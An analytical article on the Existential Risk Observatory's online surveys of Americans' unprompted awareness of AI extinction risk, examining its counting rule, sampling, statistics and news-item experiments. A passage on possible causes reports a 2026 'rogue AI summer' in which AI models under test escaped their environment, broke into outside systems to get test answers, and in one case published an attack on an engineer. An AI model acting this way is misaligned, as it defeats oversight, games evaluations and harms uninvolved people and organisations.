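# The Existential Risk Observatory's surveys of public awareness of AI extinction risk, 2022–2026

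## The question, the respondents and the rule for counting someone as aware

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or a comparably permanent catastrophe. Some researchers and campaigners consider advanced AI such a risk, and since December 2022 the Existential Risk Observatory, a small Dutch non-profit, has tried to find out how many Americans have that idea in mind. It asks online samples of US adults to name three likely causes of human extinction and counts those who name AI as "aware". By this measure, awareness rose from 7% in the first survey to 34% in one reported in August 2026.

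Otto Barten, a physicist and sustainable-energy engineer by training, founded the Existential Risk Observatory in Amsterdam in May 2021 and directs it. It set out to reduce the risk of human extinction by informing public debate, and its overarching goal was greater awareness. It first measured progress by the number of articles in major Dutch news outlets that mentioned "existential risk" in a relevant context, which it hoped to raise by at least 25% by the end of March 2022. Article counts measure news coverage but give little indication of what readers take away. The surveys began at the end of 2022.

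The Observatory campaigns to raise the awareness that it measures. Its staff place articles in the press, organise debates and advise policymakers. In a funding appeal, Barten cited the then-current figure of about 15% and argued that low awareness is a major reason why bills such as SB-1047, a Californian proposal on AI safety, do not become law. The same appeal estimated that $35,000 would pay for roughly two pieces in leading media and ten supporting ones. The people who decide which answers count as awareness therefore have a stake in the total. It is hard to say which way this would bias the results, since the Observatory can show donors a low figure as evidence that its work is needed or a rising one as evidence that its work is effective. Barten offers the data to anyone who asks, so an outsider could easily check the total by recounting the answers.

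### An open question

The Existential Risk Observatory uses an open question, which asks respondents to write down, in their own words and from most to least probable, three events that they believe "could potentially cause human extinction within the next 100 years". Many other polls on this subject use a closed question, in which respondents choose from options the pollster supplies. Respondents who see "artificial intelligence" among those options get the idea from the pollster, and Barten wanted to know how many people connect AI with extinction without such a hint.

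Whether respondents answer an open question or choose from a list matters a good deal. In the summer of 2024, Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that advises funders, put nearly the same open question to 1,452 British adults, and 9% named AI. In an earlier YouGov poll, 17% had picked it from a list. Rethink Priorities suggests that people may never have thought of AI as an extinction risk but find it plausible once they see it listed, or that they may have thought of it but not say so because it might look silly. If the list gives people the idea, the open question works as Barten wants. If people are holding back, the open question misses some who are aware, and part of any later rise could come from people becoming more willing to name AI as the subject grows respectable.

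The Observatory recruits respondents through Prolific, an online platform that lets researchers filter paid survey participants. It admits US residents aged 18 or over who are fluent in English, and gives its sample size as 300. The early figures were by-products of experiments on news coverage. The Existential Risk Observatory's *AI X-risk in the News* (2023) describes the procedure used in April 2023, with a sample of 350. Seven groups of 50 people answered the question, read or watched a news item about AI risk, and answered again. The Observatory based the awareness figure only on the first answers, since the news item would have influenced the second.

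Then comes the sorting. A respondent who mentions AI or something similar in any of the three places counts as aware, and everyone else counts as unaware. "Robots" and "computers" qualify. "Technology" does not. Four invented answer sheets show how the rule works:

| Respondent | Most probable | Second | Third | Aware? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | Nuclear war | Climate change | A pandemic | No |
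| Ben | Climate change | An asteroid | Robots taking over | Yes |
| Carla | AI | Nuclear war | Climate change | Yes |
| Dev | Nuclear war | Technology getting out of hand | A pandemic | No |

Two of the four count as aware, or 50%. Ben counts as much as Carla, though he put robots last and may only be remembering a film. Dev is the borderline case because he may well have meant AI, but he may also have meant gene editing or new weapons. The Observatory doesn't count such people as aware. In a sample of 300, one respondent changes the result by a third of a percentage point, so ten people like Dev could change it by about three points.

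Rethink Priorities made almost the same distinction in its British survey, with one category for AI and robots and another for technology in general. Its researchers sorted the answers with a language model and then checked the results by hand. Counting "computers" is harder to defend, because a respondent who fears that a computer fault will launch the missiles would qualify as aware despite describing a nuclear war.

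Using the same rule every time makes the surveys comparable up to a point, but the public's vocabulary has changed. A person with a vague fear of machines might have written "technology" in 2022 and might write "AI" today, and would then be counted as unaware in 2022 and aware now without having changed their mind. The number of such people is unknown, but the effect would inflate the measured rise in awareness.

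### What a place in the top three can and cannot tell

"Aware" is a loose term for what this procedure measures, because it counts some people who know the argument about AI and extinction as unaware. They might think the argument is mistaken and list nuclear war, climate change and a pandemic instead, or accept it but consider three other causes more likely.

This objection came up when Barten posted the December 2025 result on the online forum LessWrong. Barten agreed with it but doubted that it makes much difference. He thought that the public sees human extinction as extremely unlikely, "almost absurd", and that very few people have three other serious extinction worries. If that is right, an American who takes AI seriously will nearly always have room to list it.

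The British survey seems to count against this reply, because the great majority of respondents filled all three places, most often with climate change, nuclear weapons and pandemics. But a form with three spaces encourages three answers, and people can list a risk without worrying much about it. In the YouGov poll, respondents could choose *up to* three causes, and Rethink Priorities inferred from the totals that most people probably chose two, which fits Barten's view better.

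The reply seems sound for people who are seriously worried about AI, since they would presumably rank it above answers they add only to complete the form. It works less well for people who have heard the claim and find it faintly plausible, because they fill the three places with more familiar answers and leave AI out. There is a hint of this crowding-out in the British data. Voters for Reform UK, a right-wing party, tended to name AI more often than other voters did, and Rethink Priorities suggests this may be simply because fewer of them used one of their three answers on climate change. Its researchers are cautious about the pattern and have no firm explanation for it.

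The question probably undercounts awareness in the ordinary sense of having heard of the risk. It comes closer to measuring how many people think of AI when they consider the most likely ways for humanity to end, which is a stricter test. One LessWrong commenter made a similar point about campaigning, arguing that if the goal was awareness, a quarter of the public putting AI in its top three means the goal is "just about accomplished".

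Barten also accepted a second criticism, that a place in the top three doesn't show how probable a respondent thinks extinction is. Two people can both write "AI" in second place even if one thinks the chance of extinction this century is one in a million and the other thinks it is one in three. The question's wording doesn't resolve this, because many very improbable events "could potentially" kill everyone.

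The Observatory has also asked respondents to give the risk as a percentage, but Barten trusts those answers less. He reports that many respondents "would just give a number (sometimes high)" even if they saw no existential risk from AI. The Observatory's first study lends this some support. Before seeing any news item, its 500 American and Dutch participants gave AI an average 13.5% chance of causing human extinction within a century, although only 7% of the Americans had named AI unprompted. An earlier US survey by Rethink Priorities found a median of around 15%, although the most common answer was about 1%.

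People who have never considered AI extinction risk will usually still give a percentage when asked for one. With the open question they just name something else, which is the best argument for Barten's choice. The percentages still have some value, because people can form a reasonable view of a risk on first hearing about it, and a researcher who wants to know how *likely* the public thinks extinction is has to ask. Barten says the two methods usually showed similar trends, which is some reassurance about the direction of change but not about the level.

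Barten concedes that not every participant takes all the questions seriously and that some answers obviously contradict each other. He therefore did not consider the 24% of December 2025 very meaningful by itself, and he repeated the caveat for the newer figure in the Existential Risk Observatory's *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* (2026). He puts more weight on the trend, which is reasonable as long as the amount of carelessness stays about the same, because it would then distort every survey in much the same way. But careless people might write whatever is in the news, which by 2026 was very often AI. To guard against the worst cases, Rethink Priorities excluded anyone who gave more than one nonsensical answer.

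### Who the respondents are

Prolific's filters guarantee the respondents' country, age and language, but they do not make 300 paid volunteers representative of the United States. The Observatory also does not weight its results so that each group counts in proportion to its share of the population. Strictly speaking, the 34% describes a group of Prolific users, so the title of the August 2026 post overstates the result when it refers to "the US public".

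A commenter called Peter questioned the sample in 2023 on the Effective Altruism Forum, where the Existential Risk Observatory had posted its results on support for a pause in AI development. Peter wrote that Prolific's users are "quite liberal and quite educated", and that 74% of them had voted for Joe Biden over Donald Trump. Biden's share of the votes cast for the two men in 2020 was about 52%. Peter also asked whether 300 people were enough. On sample size, the Observatory replied that a small sample is enough to show awareness going from 5% to 50%, but that a difference of one point would need a much larger one. It added that it would welcome bigger studies by others.

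The answer is fair, but it does not address the sample's political lean. Surveying more people from a politically unbalanced pool only gives a more precise estimate for that pool. If, hypothetically, 30% of Biden voters and 10% of Trump voters named AI, a sample with 74% Biden voters would show about 25% awareness. Weighting the sample to match the real vote would lower that to about 20%.

It is unclear whether the true gap is close to that size, or even runs in that direction. Rethink Priorities also recruited on Prolific but weighted its British results by age, ethnicity, gender, region, education and vote. It found no clear link between education and naming AI, and the voters most likely to name it were on the right. If Americans resembled the British in this, a liberal and educated sample would not exaggerate awareness and might even understate it. That is a large assumption, which the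 Observatory could test by weighting its own data.

Even weighting by vote and education would not correct for the fact that these respondents earn money by answering surveys on a computer, and that many of them know AI at first hand. In July 2026, Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues surveyed 2,500 Prolific workers in the United States, Britain and Canada for *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (2026), and about 63% said they used ChatGPT at least weekly. Such people may well think of AI sooner than the general public does. This matters less for comparisons over time, provided that the mix of people on Prolific has stayed roughly the same since 2022.

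Some respondents may also let a chatbot write their answers, and a chatbot asked to list three causes of human extinction could easily include AI. Sehgal and colleagues matched the ChatGPT histories of 408 weekly users to 712,930 Prolific submissions. They found AI help in 1% of the submissions, with no increase over more than three years. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, suspected AI help in 8% of answers to a short Prolific survey with open questions. There is no evidence that chatbot use affected the Observatory's surveys.

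## The US results from December 2022 to August 2026

The Existential Risk Observatory has published five US figures for awareness in this sense.

| Survey | Aware | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| December 2022 | 7% | ±2.9 points |
| April 2023 | 12% | ±3.7 points |
| April 2024 | 15% | ±4.0 points |
| December 2025 | 24% | ±4.8 points |
| August 2026 (as reported) | 34% | ±5.4 points |

The Observatory gave no margins of error with these figures. The margins in the table assume a random sample of 300 people for each survey. Barten dates the newest survey only as "today", so the month is approximate. The Observatory does not seem to have published a later figure by early December 2026.

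The first survey took place within weeks of OpenAI's release of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Some respondents had probably tried the chatbot already, though most of the news coverage was still to come. By April 2023, at least 80% of respondents in every group said they knew ChatGPT. The 7% and 12% figures both come from answers respondents gave before they saw any news item.

### How much of the rise could be chance

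Even a perfectly random sample of 300 people will differ somewhat from the population. The usual formula for the 95% margin of error is

margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

where p is the share who named AI and n is the number of respondents. For the latest survey, √(0.34 × 0.66 / 300) is about 0.027, and multiplying by 1.96 gives 0.054, or 5.4 points. If many pollsters each drew 300 people at random from the same population, about 95% of them would get a result within roughly that distance of the true share.

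A comparison of two surveys has to allow for chance in both. The square root in the formula is the standard error of one survey. The standard error of the change between two surveys is the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors. Dividing the change by its standard error gives z. If nothing had really changed, z would be above 1.96 or below −1.96 only one time in twenty.

| Period | Change in points | 95% margin | z |
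|---|---|---|---|
| December 2022 to April 2023 | +5 | ±4.7 | 2.1 |
| April 2023 to April 2024 | +3 | ±5.5 | 1.1 |
| April 2024 to December 2025 | +9 | ±6.3 | 2.8 |
| December 2025 to August 2026 | +10 | ±7.2 | 2.7 |
| Whole period | +27 | ±6.1 | 8.7 |

The overall rise is more than four times its margin of error, so sampling chance can't explain it. The rise from 12% to 15% amounts to nine people in 300 and could easily be due to chance. The last two rises are too large to be due to chance.

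The rise after ChatGPT's release is statistically significant on the ordinary test, but running four tests increases the chance of a false positive. A common correction for this raises the threshold to a z of about 2.5, which the last two rises exceed but this one doesn't. Awareness probably did go up in early 2023, but the evidence is weaker than for the later rises.

These margins cover only sampling error, not careless answers, people now writing "AI" where they once wrote "technology", or the political lean of Prolific's users. This lean may affect the measured trend. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, the share of liberals concerned about AI ending humanity rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in 2026, while the share of conservatives barely changed. If unprompted awareness followed the same pattern, a liberal sample would exaggerate the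 rise. Biden voters made up 74% of Prolific's users, by the figure that Peter quoted, and about 52% of the two-party vote. If, in the extreme case, they accounted for the whole 27-point rise, the rise among all voters would be about 19 points, which is still large.

The Existential Risk Observatory's reports also contain a few errors. In 2023 it described the rise in awareness from 6.9% to 12.3% as "a growth of 178 percent". The second figure is 178% of the first, so the growth is 78%. Growth of 178% would have taken awareness to about 19%.

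The reported sample sizes are also slightly inconsistent. The original report on April 2023 gives 350 respondents, while Barten's later posts give 300 for the whole series. The first sample was probably not exactly 300 either, since 20 people out of 300 would be 6.7% and 21 would be 7.0%. In the 2026 post, Barten writes of "the four surveys we ran" but lists five results, apparently because he reused the text of the December post. These discrepancies make little difference to the results. With 350 respondents instead of 300, the margin of error for April 2023 falls from 3.7 points to 3.4.

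### Whether the curve is steepening

The title of Barten's 2026 post ends with the claim that "the curve is steepening", but in the text he calls this idea somewhat speculative. He thinks awareness is rising faster than in the previous two years, perhaps as fast as after ChatGPT's release, though he adds that the small number of surveys leaves this uncertain.

The surveys came at irregular intervals, so the fair comparison is in points per month:

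| Period | Months | Points per month |
|---|---|---|
| December 2022 to April 2023 | 4 | 1.25 |
| April 2023 to April 2024 | 12 | 0.25 |
| April 2024 to December 2025 | 20 | 0.45 |
| December 2025 to August 2026 | 8 | 1.25 |

Taken at face value, these numbers support Barten's claim. Awareness rose nearly three times as fast in 2026 as in the preceding period, and as fast as in early 2023. But each rate is calculated from two uncertain survey results, and the December 2025 survey ends one period and starts the next. If its result was too low by chance, the earlier rise would look slower than it was and the later one faster.

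The test has to take this double role into account. With p₃, p₄ and p₅ for the last three results, the change of pace is

(p₅ − p₄)/8 − (p₄ − p₃)/20

which comes to 0.80 points per month. Its standard error is about 0.56, so z is about 1.4. Even if awareness had risen at a constant pace since April 2024, chance would produce a change of pace at least this large, in one direction or the other, about 15% of the time.

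If awareness had kept rising at 0.45 points a month after December 2025, about 28% of respondents in the latest survey, or 83 out of 300, would have named AI. About 102 did. The evidence that awareness is rising faster is therefore a difference of about 19 people, and the earlier surveys' results are uncertain too.

Other reasonable choices give similar results. Measuring the earlier pace from April 2023 instead of April 2024 raises z to about 1.7, and moving the last survey a month earlier or later puts z between 1.3 and 1.6. The same five percentages from samples of about 570 would have passed the usual significance test, so the Observatory could plausibly settle the question by doubling its sample in future surveys.

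The word "steepening" is also somewhat ambiguous, because anything that grows by a constant percentage gains more points each month than the last, even if the process behind it hasn't changed. Measured as a percentage, growth went from about 2.4% a month to about 4.5%, and z for the difference is only 0.9. The curve may well be steeper now than in 2024, but showing that something new is driving it would take much better data.

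### Possible causes

The Observatory suggested in 2023 that the surge in media coverage of ChatGPT may have caused the first rise. That is plausible, but people can know about a chatbot without connecting AI with human extinction. News outlets were also publishing direct warnings by then, and the Observatory took the items for its April 2023 experiment from *Time*, CNN and *The Economist*, among others.

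Later events make the media explanation look less straightforward. In May 2023 hundreds of researchers and executives, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, signed a one-sentence statement about the risk of extinction from AI, and newspapers around the world reported it. In April 2024 the Observatory measured awareness only three points higher than a year earlier. Given the margin of error, the true rise could have been eight points, and people may have forgotten the story by then, but the result gives no sign of a large and lasting effect.

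Barten's personal impression is that the 2026 rise came from faster progress in AI capabilities and from "the rogue AI summer" and its media coverage. The phrase refers to a series of incidents in which AI models under test attacked computers outside their test environments.

The best-known incident began on 9 July 2026. According to the Michael Dukakis Institute's *The Summer Of Rogue AI*, OpenAI models in an internal test of hacking ability escaped their test environment, reached the open internet and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The writer Cal Newport explains in *Has AI Gone Rogue?* that the system was trying to do well on the test by breaking into the server of the company that stored the answers. AP's *OpenAI Says Rogue AI Models Broke Free From Human Control*, published on 23 July, compared the episode to science fiction. Anthropic soon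 disclosed that its own models had gained unauthorised access to real systems.

The Center for AI Safety's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* describes an open letter of 28 July in which more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies discussed the possible automation of AI research. On 7 August, OpenAI said it had paused parts of the development of its Astra model because of the model's progress in coding and cybersecurity (X-Risk Daily, *X-Risk Weekly*, 2026). On 18 August, it said it would slow its model development.

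Such stories might lead someone to list AI as an extinction risk. They also gave journalists a reason to take up an argument that many had left alone. In May, the journalist who wrote The Star's *When AI goes rogue* (2026) met Nate Soares, who co-wrote the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Soares was baffled that so few reporters were writing about the threat to human survival. Other issues seemed more pressing to the journalist, who didn't write about it until early August, after the OpenAI incident.

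The Observatory has no survey from the spring or early summer of 2026. Its results come from before the year began and from about August, so anything that happened in between could explain the change. Stories about rogue AI were already circulating in March, when Fortune (2026) reported three incidents in three weeks, including one in which an AI agent published an attack on a software engineer who had rejected its code. If a June survey had found 32%, the July incidents could hardly be the main cause, whereas a result of 25% would make Barten's explanation look strong.

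The nine-point rise before December 2025 is another difficulty, because it happened without a rogue AI summer. Soares's book, published in September 2025, and ordinary experience with chatbots, which improved and spread throughout the period, may both have contributed. Five results give only four intervals, so almost anything that grew between 2022 and 2026 will appear to match them, including model capabilities, the number of users, the volume of news and the number of warnings from researchers.

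More frequent surveys would help separate these causes. The Observatory could also ask respondents whether they had heard of the Hugging Face incident and compare those who had with those who hadn't. However, people who follow AI news would be more likely both to know about it and to name AI anyway. Experiments with news items can show that coverage can change answers, but not how much of the national rise it caused.

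Extinction warnings became even more prominent in September, too late to affect the survey reported in August. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026) quotes the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano as saying that "most people could die". If such coverage has a large effect, another survey in late 2026 should show it.

### Is a quarter of the public enough?

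In December 2025 the Existential Risk Observatory concluded from the 24% result that awareness was "robustly rising", that an appreciable minority was concerned, and that a majority for regulation aimed specifically at extinction risk was still unlikely. The tests above support the claim about rising awareness, but the claim about concern goes a little beyond what the survey question measured.

The LessWrong commenter who thought the goal was nearly accomplished drew a different lesson from the same result, citing a line, loosely attributed to *The Art of War*, about being able to recognise victory when it comes. The implication was presumably that campaigners should then move on to something else.

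This seems largely right about awareness alone, given how strict the test is. But Barten wants awareness mainly for what it might lead to. He argues in the 2026 post that it makes "meaningful risk mitigation", including US or global regulation, significantly more likely, and that people who are aware of the risk often support far-reaching measures. On that view, campaigners should stop raising awareness when governments act or when more of it no longer helps.

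The main disagreement is over whether more awareness helps. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), a paper on communicating AI risk, argues that elites and institutions largely decide policy on issues the public gives little priority. If so, a person who writes "AI" on a survey form but never votes or calls a representative because of it puts little pressure on policymakers. That counts against Barten's hope that awareness alone will bring regulation. It also suggests a more useful version of the commenter's advice, which is to spend additional money on making the issue matter to people who have already heard of it.

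Commenting on the Rethink Priorities survey in Britain, Barten also raised the more hopeful possibility that AI risk might have a tipping point, which he said research on other subjects puts between 10% and 25% awareness. He did not name the research, but the ends of the range match two well-known studies.

The 10% figure probably comes from *Social Consensus through the Influence of Committed Minorities* (2011), in which Xie and colleagues simulated how opinions spread. Each simulated person held opinion A, opinion B or both. At each step, one person voiced an opinion they held to another. If the listener already held that opinion, both people kept only that one. Otherwise, the listener added it to their own. A committed minority always held only A. A large population would take an extremely long time to adopt A if this minority was smaller than about 10%, but would do so quickly if it was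 larger.

The 25% fits the results of *Experimental Evidence for Tipping Points in Social Convention* (Centola, Becker and colleagues, 2018). The researchers put 194 people into ten online groups and paid them for agreeing with a partner on a name for a pictured face. Once a group had settled on a name, accomplices of the researchers began to insist on another. The new name took over only in groups where accomplices made up about a quarter of the members or more.

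Neither study offers much evidence about unprompted awareness. The minorities in both pushed one option at every opportunity and never gave way, whereas a survey respondent who ranks robots third may never have mentioned the subject to anyone. Participants in the experiment also had a reason to switch because they earned money by using the same name as their partners, but nobody is paid for sharing a neighbour's view of human extinction. Finally, a convention has to displace its rival, while respondents can list AI alongside nuclear war and climate change.

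The apparent acceleration in awareness after December 2025, when it stood at 24%, is weak evidence of a tipping point, because the change of pace is within the range of chance and coincided with a summer of alarming news. A better test would be to ask respondents how often they talk about AI risk and whether they have tried to persuade anyone. Their answers would give some idea of how large the committed minority is.

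## How news items changed estimates of the risk and support for a pause

In the Observatory's two experiments on news coverage, which also produced its first two awareness figures, groups of 50 people answered the same questions before and after reading one article or watching one video. They listed three possible causes of human extinction and estimated the probability that AI would cause it within a century.

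Alexia Georgiadis wrote the first study, which had 500 American and Dutch participants. Otto Barten's *Paper Summary* (2023) gives its main results. The ten news items included a CNN video on Stephen Hawking's warnings, a clip of Elon Musk, and articles from *Vox*, *The Washington Post* and the Dutch newspaper *Trouw*.

Georgiadis measured awareness with two indicators. The first, Human Extinction Events, counts participants as more aware if they named AI only after seeing the item or ranked it higher than before. By this measure, awareness rose in 40% of participants on average, ranging from 26% for the weakest item to 64% for the strongest. The second, Human Extinction Percentage, is the participants' estimate of the probability of extinction. The mean estimate rose from 13.5% to 20.3%.

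Videos had a larger effect than articles, apparently by 4.8 points on average. The effect was 4.3 points larger for women than for men, and 3.0 points larger for people with a bachelor's degree than for people with other levels of education. All three differences were statistically significant, but the comparison of formats included only three videos and seven articles. The three Dutch-language items were all articles, so the difference between formats could reflect a difference between Dutch and American participants.

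Two commenters disagreed about why the CNN video did so well, and results from one video aren't enough to tell who was right. Geoffrey Miller thought Hawking's reputation might explain it. Jakub Kraus replied that a CNBC article mostly about Hawking had unremarkable effects, and that most of the CNN video is an interview with the author James Barrat, who speaks very smoothly.

In its second study, in April 2023, the Existential Risk Observatory showed seven news items to Americans only and added a question asking them to rate their concern from 0 to 10.

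| News item | Named AI or ranked it higher | Rise in mean probability (points) | Rise in mean concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Economist* | 52% | 8 | 1.5 |
| CNN (Stuart Russell) | 48% | 9 | 1.5 |
| CNBC (Gary Marcus) | 48% | 9 | 1.3 |
| *TIME* (Eliezer Yudkowsky) | 48% | 11 | 1.3 |
| *TIME* (Barten and Roman Yampolskiy) | 30–48% | 4 | 1.3 |
| Fox News article | about 30% | 4 | 0.9 |
| Fox News video | about 30% | 8 | 0.7 |

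Barten had written one of the *TIME* articles with the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, so the Observatory was testing its own director's work. The article tied for last place for the rise in estimated probability. (The range in the table follows from the article's place in the ranking.)

### Whether the items caused the changes

Neither study had a control group, which would have answered the questions twice with an unrelated item in between. Some people give a different answer the second time whatever they have read. Others give the answer they think the researchers want (experimenter demand). The purpose of a survey is easy to guess when it asks about extinction, shows an article about AI and extinction, and then asks again.

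The scoring is also a problem, because it counts people whose estimates rise without subtracting those whose estimates fall. Suppose 50 people estimate the probability, read an article about gardening and estimate it again. Fifteen have forgotten their first answer and give a slightly higher one, fifteen give a slightly lower one, and twenty repeat their first answer. The average hasn't changed, but by the Observatory's rule awareness has risen in 30% of the group.

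Vasco Grilo raised this objection under the summary of the first study and suggested using the change in the mean instead, which would account for decreases and for the size of each change. Barten answered that the full paper also compares means and conceded that the methodology section should have said so more clearly. This is a good answer for the probabilities, because the rise of 6.8 points is a difference between two means and so already includes people who lowered their estimates.

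The flaw also matters less than it seems for the lists of causes. Everyone who counts as more aware must have AI on their second list, so at least 40% of participants named it after seeing an item, while only 7% of the Americans had named it before. Random changes of mind could hardly produce a gap that large, so the items almost certainly led people to list AI. It is less clear whether people changed their view of the risk or listed AI because they had just spent several minutes on the subject.

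A later study gives some idea of how much estimates move at random. AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* (2024) describes four polls of about 570 Americans in total. Participants estimated the probability that advanced AI would cause human extinction or substantially disempower humanity. They then read one of eleven short arguments, rated how compelling it was and estimated the probability again. In the main poll of 500 people, 20% raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and 65% didn't change it. Under the Observatory's rule, this would count as an effect on 20% of participants, but the mean estimate rose by only about 1.3 points. If people were equally likely to raise or lower their estimates, a gap this large between the number who raised them and the number who lowered them would occur by chance about 6% of the time.

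One of the eleven arguments, that AI might contribute a great deal to music production, was a control. It was among the three worst at raising estimates of the risk, but participants rated it the third most compelling. How compelling people find an argument is therefore a poor guide to whether it has given them a reason to worry.

The small shift in this study also gives the Observatory's results some support. AI Impacts made its purpose just as obvious, yet its participants' answers barely changed, so a wish to please the researchers does not by itself produce a rise of 6.8 points. A full article or a video with a well-known scientist may be more persuasive than a paragraph of argument. The comparison is rough, though, because the two studies used different questions and AI Impacts' participants started from a mean of 24%.

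In its first poll, AI Impacts had listed counterarguments under each argument. Of the 40 participants, 21 lowered their estimate and 7 raised it. When the researchers removed the counterarguments, estimates rose overall. The first poll was small, but it raises doubt about whether the Observatory's results hold outside a survey, where people who read a warning in *TIME* may soon hear somebody dismiss it.

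Counterarguments don't always have this effect. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), Greg Kestin and Nate Soares report on an evening event at Harvard in March 2026. Soares gave a short talk arguing that advanced AI threatens human survival, and Kestin, a physicist, then put objections to him for about 35 minutes. Among the 89 people who answered the questions both before and after, 33% raised their estimate of the risk and 7% lowered it. The mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Soares could answer each objection on the spot, whereas AI Impacts' participants read counterarguments with no reply.

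This study had no control group either, and one of its two authors gave the talk. The audience had chosen to attend a talk based on Soares's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Another 40 people answered only the first questionnaire, and some of them may have left unimpressed. The most useful result is that 60% of the 15 attendees who said they had known a little about the subject raised their estimate of the risk and none lowered it, while none of the ten self-described experts raised theirs. If that pattern is general, news items will persuade fewer people as awareness grows, and the Observatory's results from 2022 and 2023 would overstate the effect the same articles could have now. But attendees described their prior knowledge only after the event, and someone who had just changed their mind might well have remembered knowing less than they did.

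### Differences between outlets

The Existential Risk Observatory concluded that items from trusted outlets have more effect. More than 80% of participants trusted *The Economist*, CNBC, CNN and *TIME* at least somewhat, compared with 55% and 62% in the two Fox News groups. Longer articles also tended to have more effect, although *The Washington Post*'s had much less than one of similar length in *Salon*. The link with length was weaker for videos.

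With 50 people per item, each percentage has a 95% margin of error of up to about 14 points. *The Economist*'s four-point lead over CNN is a difference of two people. If all seven items in the second study had the same effect, chance would typically produce a gap of about 19 points between the best and worst results, and the actual gap was about 22. For the ten items in the first study, chance would typically produce a gap of about 21 points, but the actual gap was 38, so some of those items probably worked better than others.

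Pooling the groups strengthens the evidence that Fox News raised awareness less often than other sources. About 30% of the 100 participants who saw Fox News coverage became more aware, compared with 49% of the 200 who saw the items from *The Economist*, CNBC, CNN and Yudkowsky. That difference would very rarely occur by chance, provided that the Observatory had planned the comparison before seeing the results.

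Trust is only one possible reason for this. The Fox News video covered the White House's response to concerns about AI, while Yudkowsky's article argued for shutting down AI development altogether. These messages would probably have different effects even in the same newspaper. The Fox News video's ranking also varied across the three measures. It came last for concern but raised the mean probability as much as *The Economist* did. The Observatory suspects that a few participants with very large increases pulled up the mean, since the median hardly moved. To test the effect of trust properly, the Observatory could show all participants the same article under different mastheads.

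### How long the effect lasts

Participants answered the second set of questions straight after the item, and the Observatory did not contact them again. In its summary of the first study, the Observatory wrote that, according to previous research, about half of such effects persist. In an earlier post on its 2021 results, it wrote that 15–20% of readers change their opinion after reading an op-ed and that about half of those changes last.

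These figures match the results of an experiment in *The Long-lasting Effects of Newspaper Op-Eds on Public Opinion* (Coppock, Ekins and Kirby, 2018). About 3,600 members of the public read either nothing or one of five libertarian op-eds on subjects such as a flat income tax. *You might not think so, but reading op-eds can change your mind* (Cummings, 2018) reports that 50% of the control group agreed with the view in a given op-ed, compared with 65–70% of those who had just read it. The gap closed by about half within 10 days and then changed little up to day 30. *The Persistence of Survey Experimental Treatment Effects* (Coppock, 2017) reports the same fraction in a study of 18 experiments on various political subjects.

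Half is therefore a reasonable first guess, but Coppock and his colleagues found that half of the difference between readers and a control group lasted. The Observatory applies that fraction to a raw before-and-after change, part of which may come from random changes in answers and respondents' wish to please. If 10 of the 40 points came from those sources and disappeared, half of the remaining 30 would last, or 15 points instead of 20.

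It is also unclear whether opinions on tax fade at the same rate as an association between AI and extinction. Coppock found that new information has more lasting effects than a message that only changes how people weigh what they already know. By that reasoning, someone who hears for the first time that AI might cause extinction could remember it for a long time, while someone who already knew the idea from *The Terminator* and only needed a reminder might soon go back to listing nuclear war, climate change and a pandemic.

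These uncertainties matter because the Observatory uses the results to raise money. In the 2024 funding appeal, Barten told donors that between 34% and 50% of readers "newly connect AI to human extinction" after reading the Observatory's articles, which he called the "conversion rate", and that about half of this remains over time. Barten disclosed that each percentage came from 50 people, but not that there was no control group or that the persistence figure came from other people's research on other subjects. Sampling error alone would widen the range to about 21% to 64%. His description also slightly overstates the share, because the indicator includes people who had already named AI and only moved it up their list, though there can't have been many of them.

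The rate also applies only to people who read the article. Survey participants are paid to read it, but newspaper readers may skip it. The post on 2021 gives the 15–20% rate right after the combined readership of 1.2 million claimed by the two newspapers that had published the Observatory's op-eds. Multiplying the two figures gives about 200,000 changed minds, but this assumes that every reader of the two newspapers read the op-eds.

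### Support for a pause

In the spring of 2023 a widely publicised open letter called for AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. The Existential Risk Observatory asked participants in its April study whether laboratories should pause, and whether the US government should impose a moratorium if they didn't do so quickly. Participants could answer Yes, No or Maybe.

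| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| **Pause by laboratories:** Yes | 24% | 39% |
| Maybe | 37% | 34% |
| No | 39% | 27% |
| **Pause imposed by government:** Yes | 22% | 35% |
| Maybe | 34% | 34% |
| No | 44% | 31% |

The Observatory reports the share of participants who answered Yes and the combined share who answered Yes or Maybe; the other figures are calculated by subtraction. The share answering Yes rose by 15 percentage points for a voluntary pause and by 13 for a compulsory one, but even after seeing a news item, only a little over a third of participants definitely wanted the government to intervene. Among people who said Yes to a voluntary pause, the share who also said Yes to a compulsory one rose from 70% to 80%. The share of all participants who wanted both therefore rose from about 17% to about 31%.

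Support for a voluntary pause was highest after the CNN and CNBC items, at 54% each. In the CNN item, the computer scientist Stuart Russell explains why AI experiments must be paused, and in the CNBC item, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argues for a six-month pause. These participants had just heard an expert recommend the policy in the question, so their answers may reflect that advice more than fear of extinction. Yes answers generally rose, but not after the Fox News items, which did not make a case for a pause in their headlines. An Oxford master's dissertation with 1,200 American participants, summarised in *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk*, also suggests that the proposed remedy matters. Fear helped create support for regulation, but conveying that regulation would be effective seemed to matter even more.

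Later accounts have dropped the distinction between Yes and Maybe. PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a pause, cites the Observatory for the claim that "support" for a government-mandated pause in the US rose from 56% to 66%. The 56% combines the 22% who said Yes in April 2023 with those who said Maybe, before participants had seen any news item. PauseAI gives no breakdown of the 66%, which probably dates from April 2024 because it appears next to that survey's awareness figure of 15%. It almost certainly includes Maybe too, because otherwise the share saying Yes would have tripled in a year in which awareness rose by three points.

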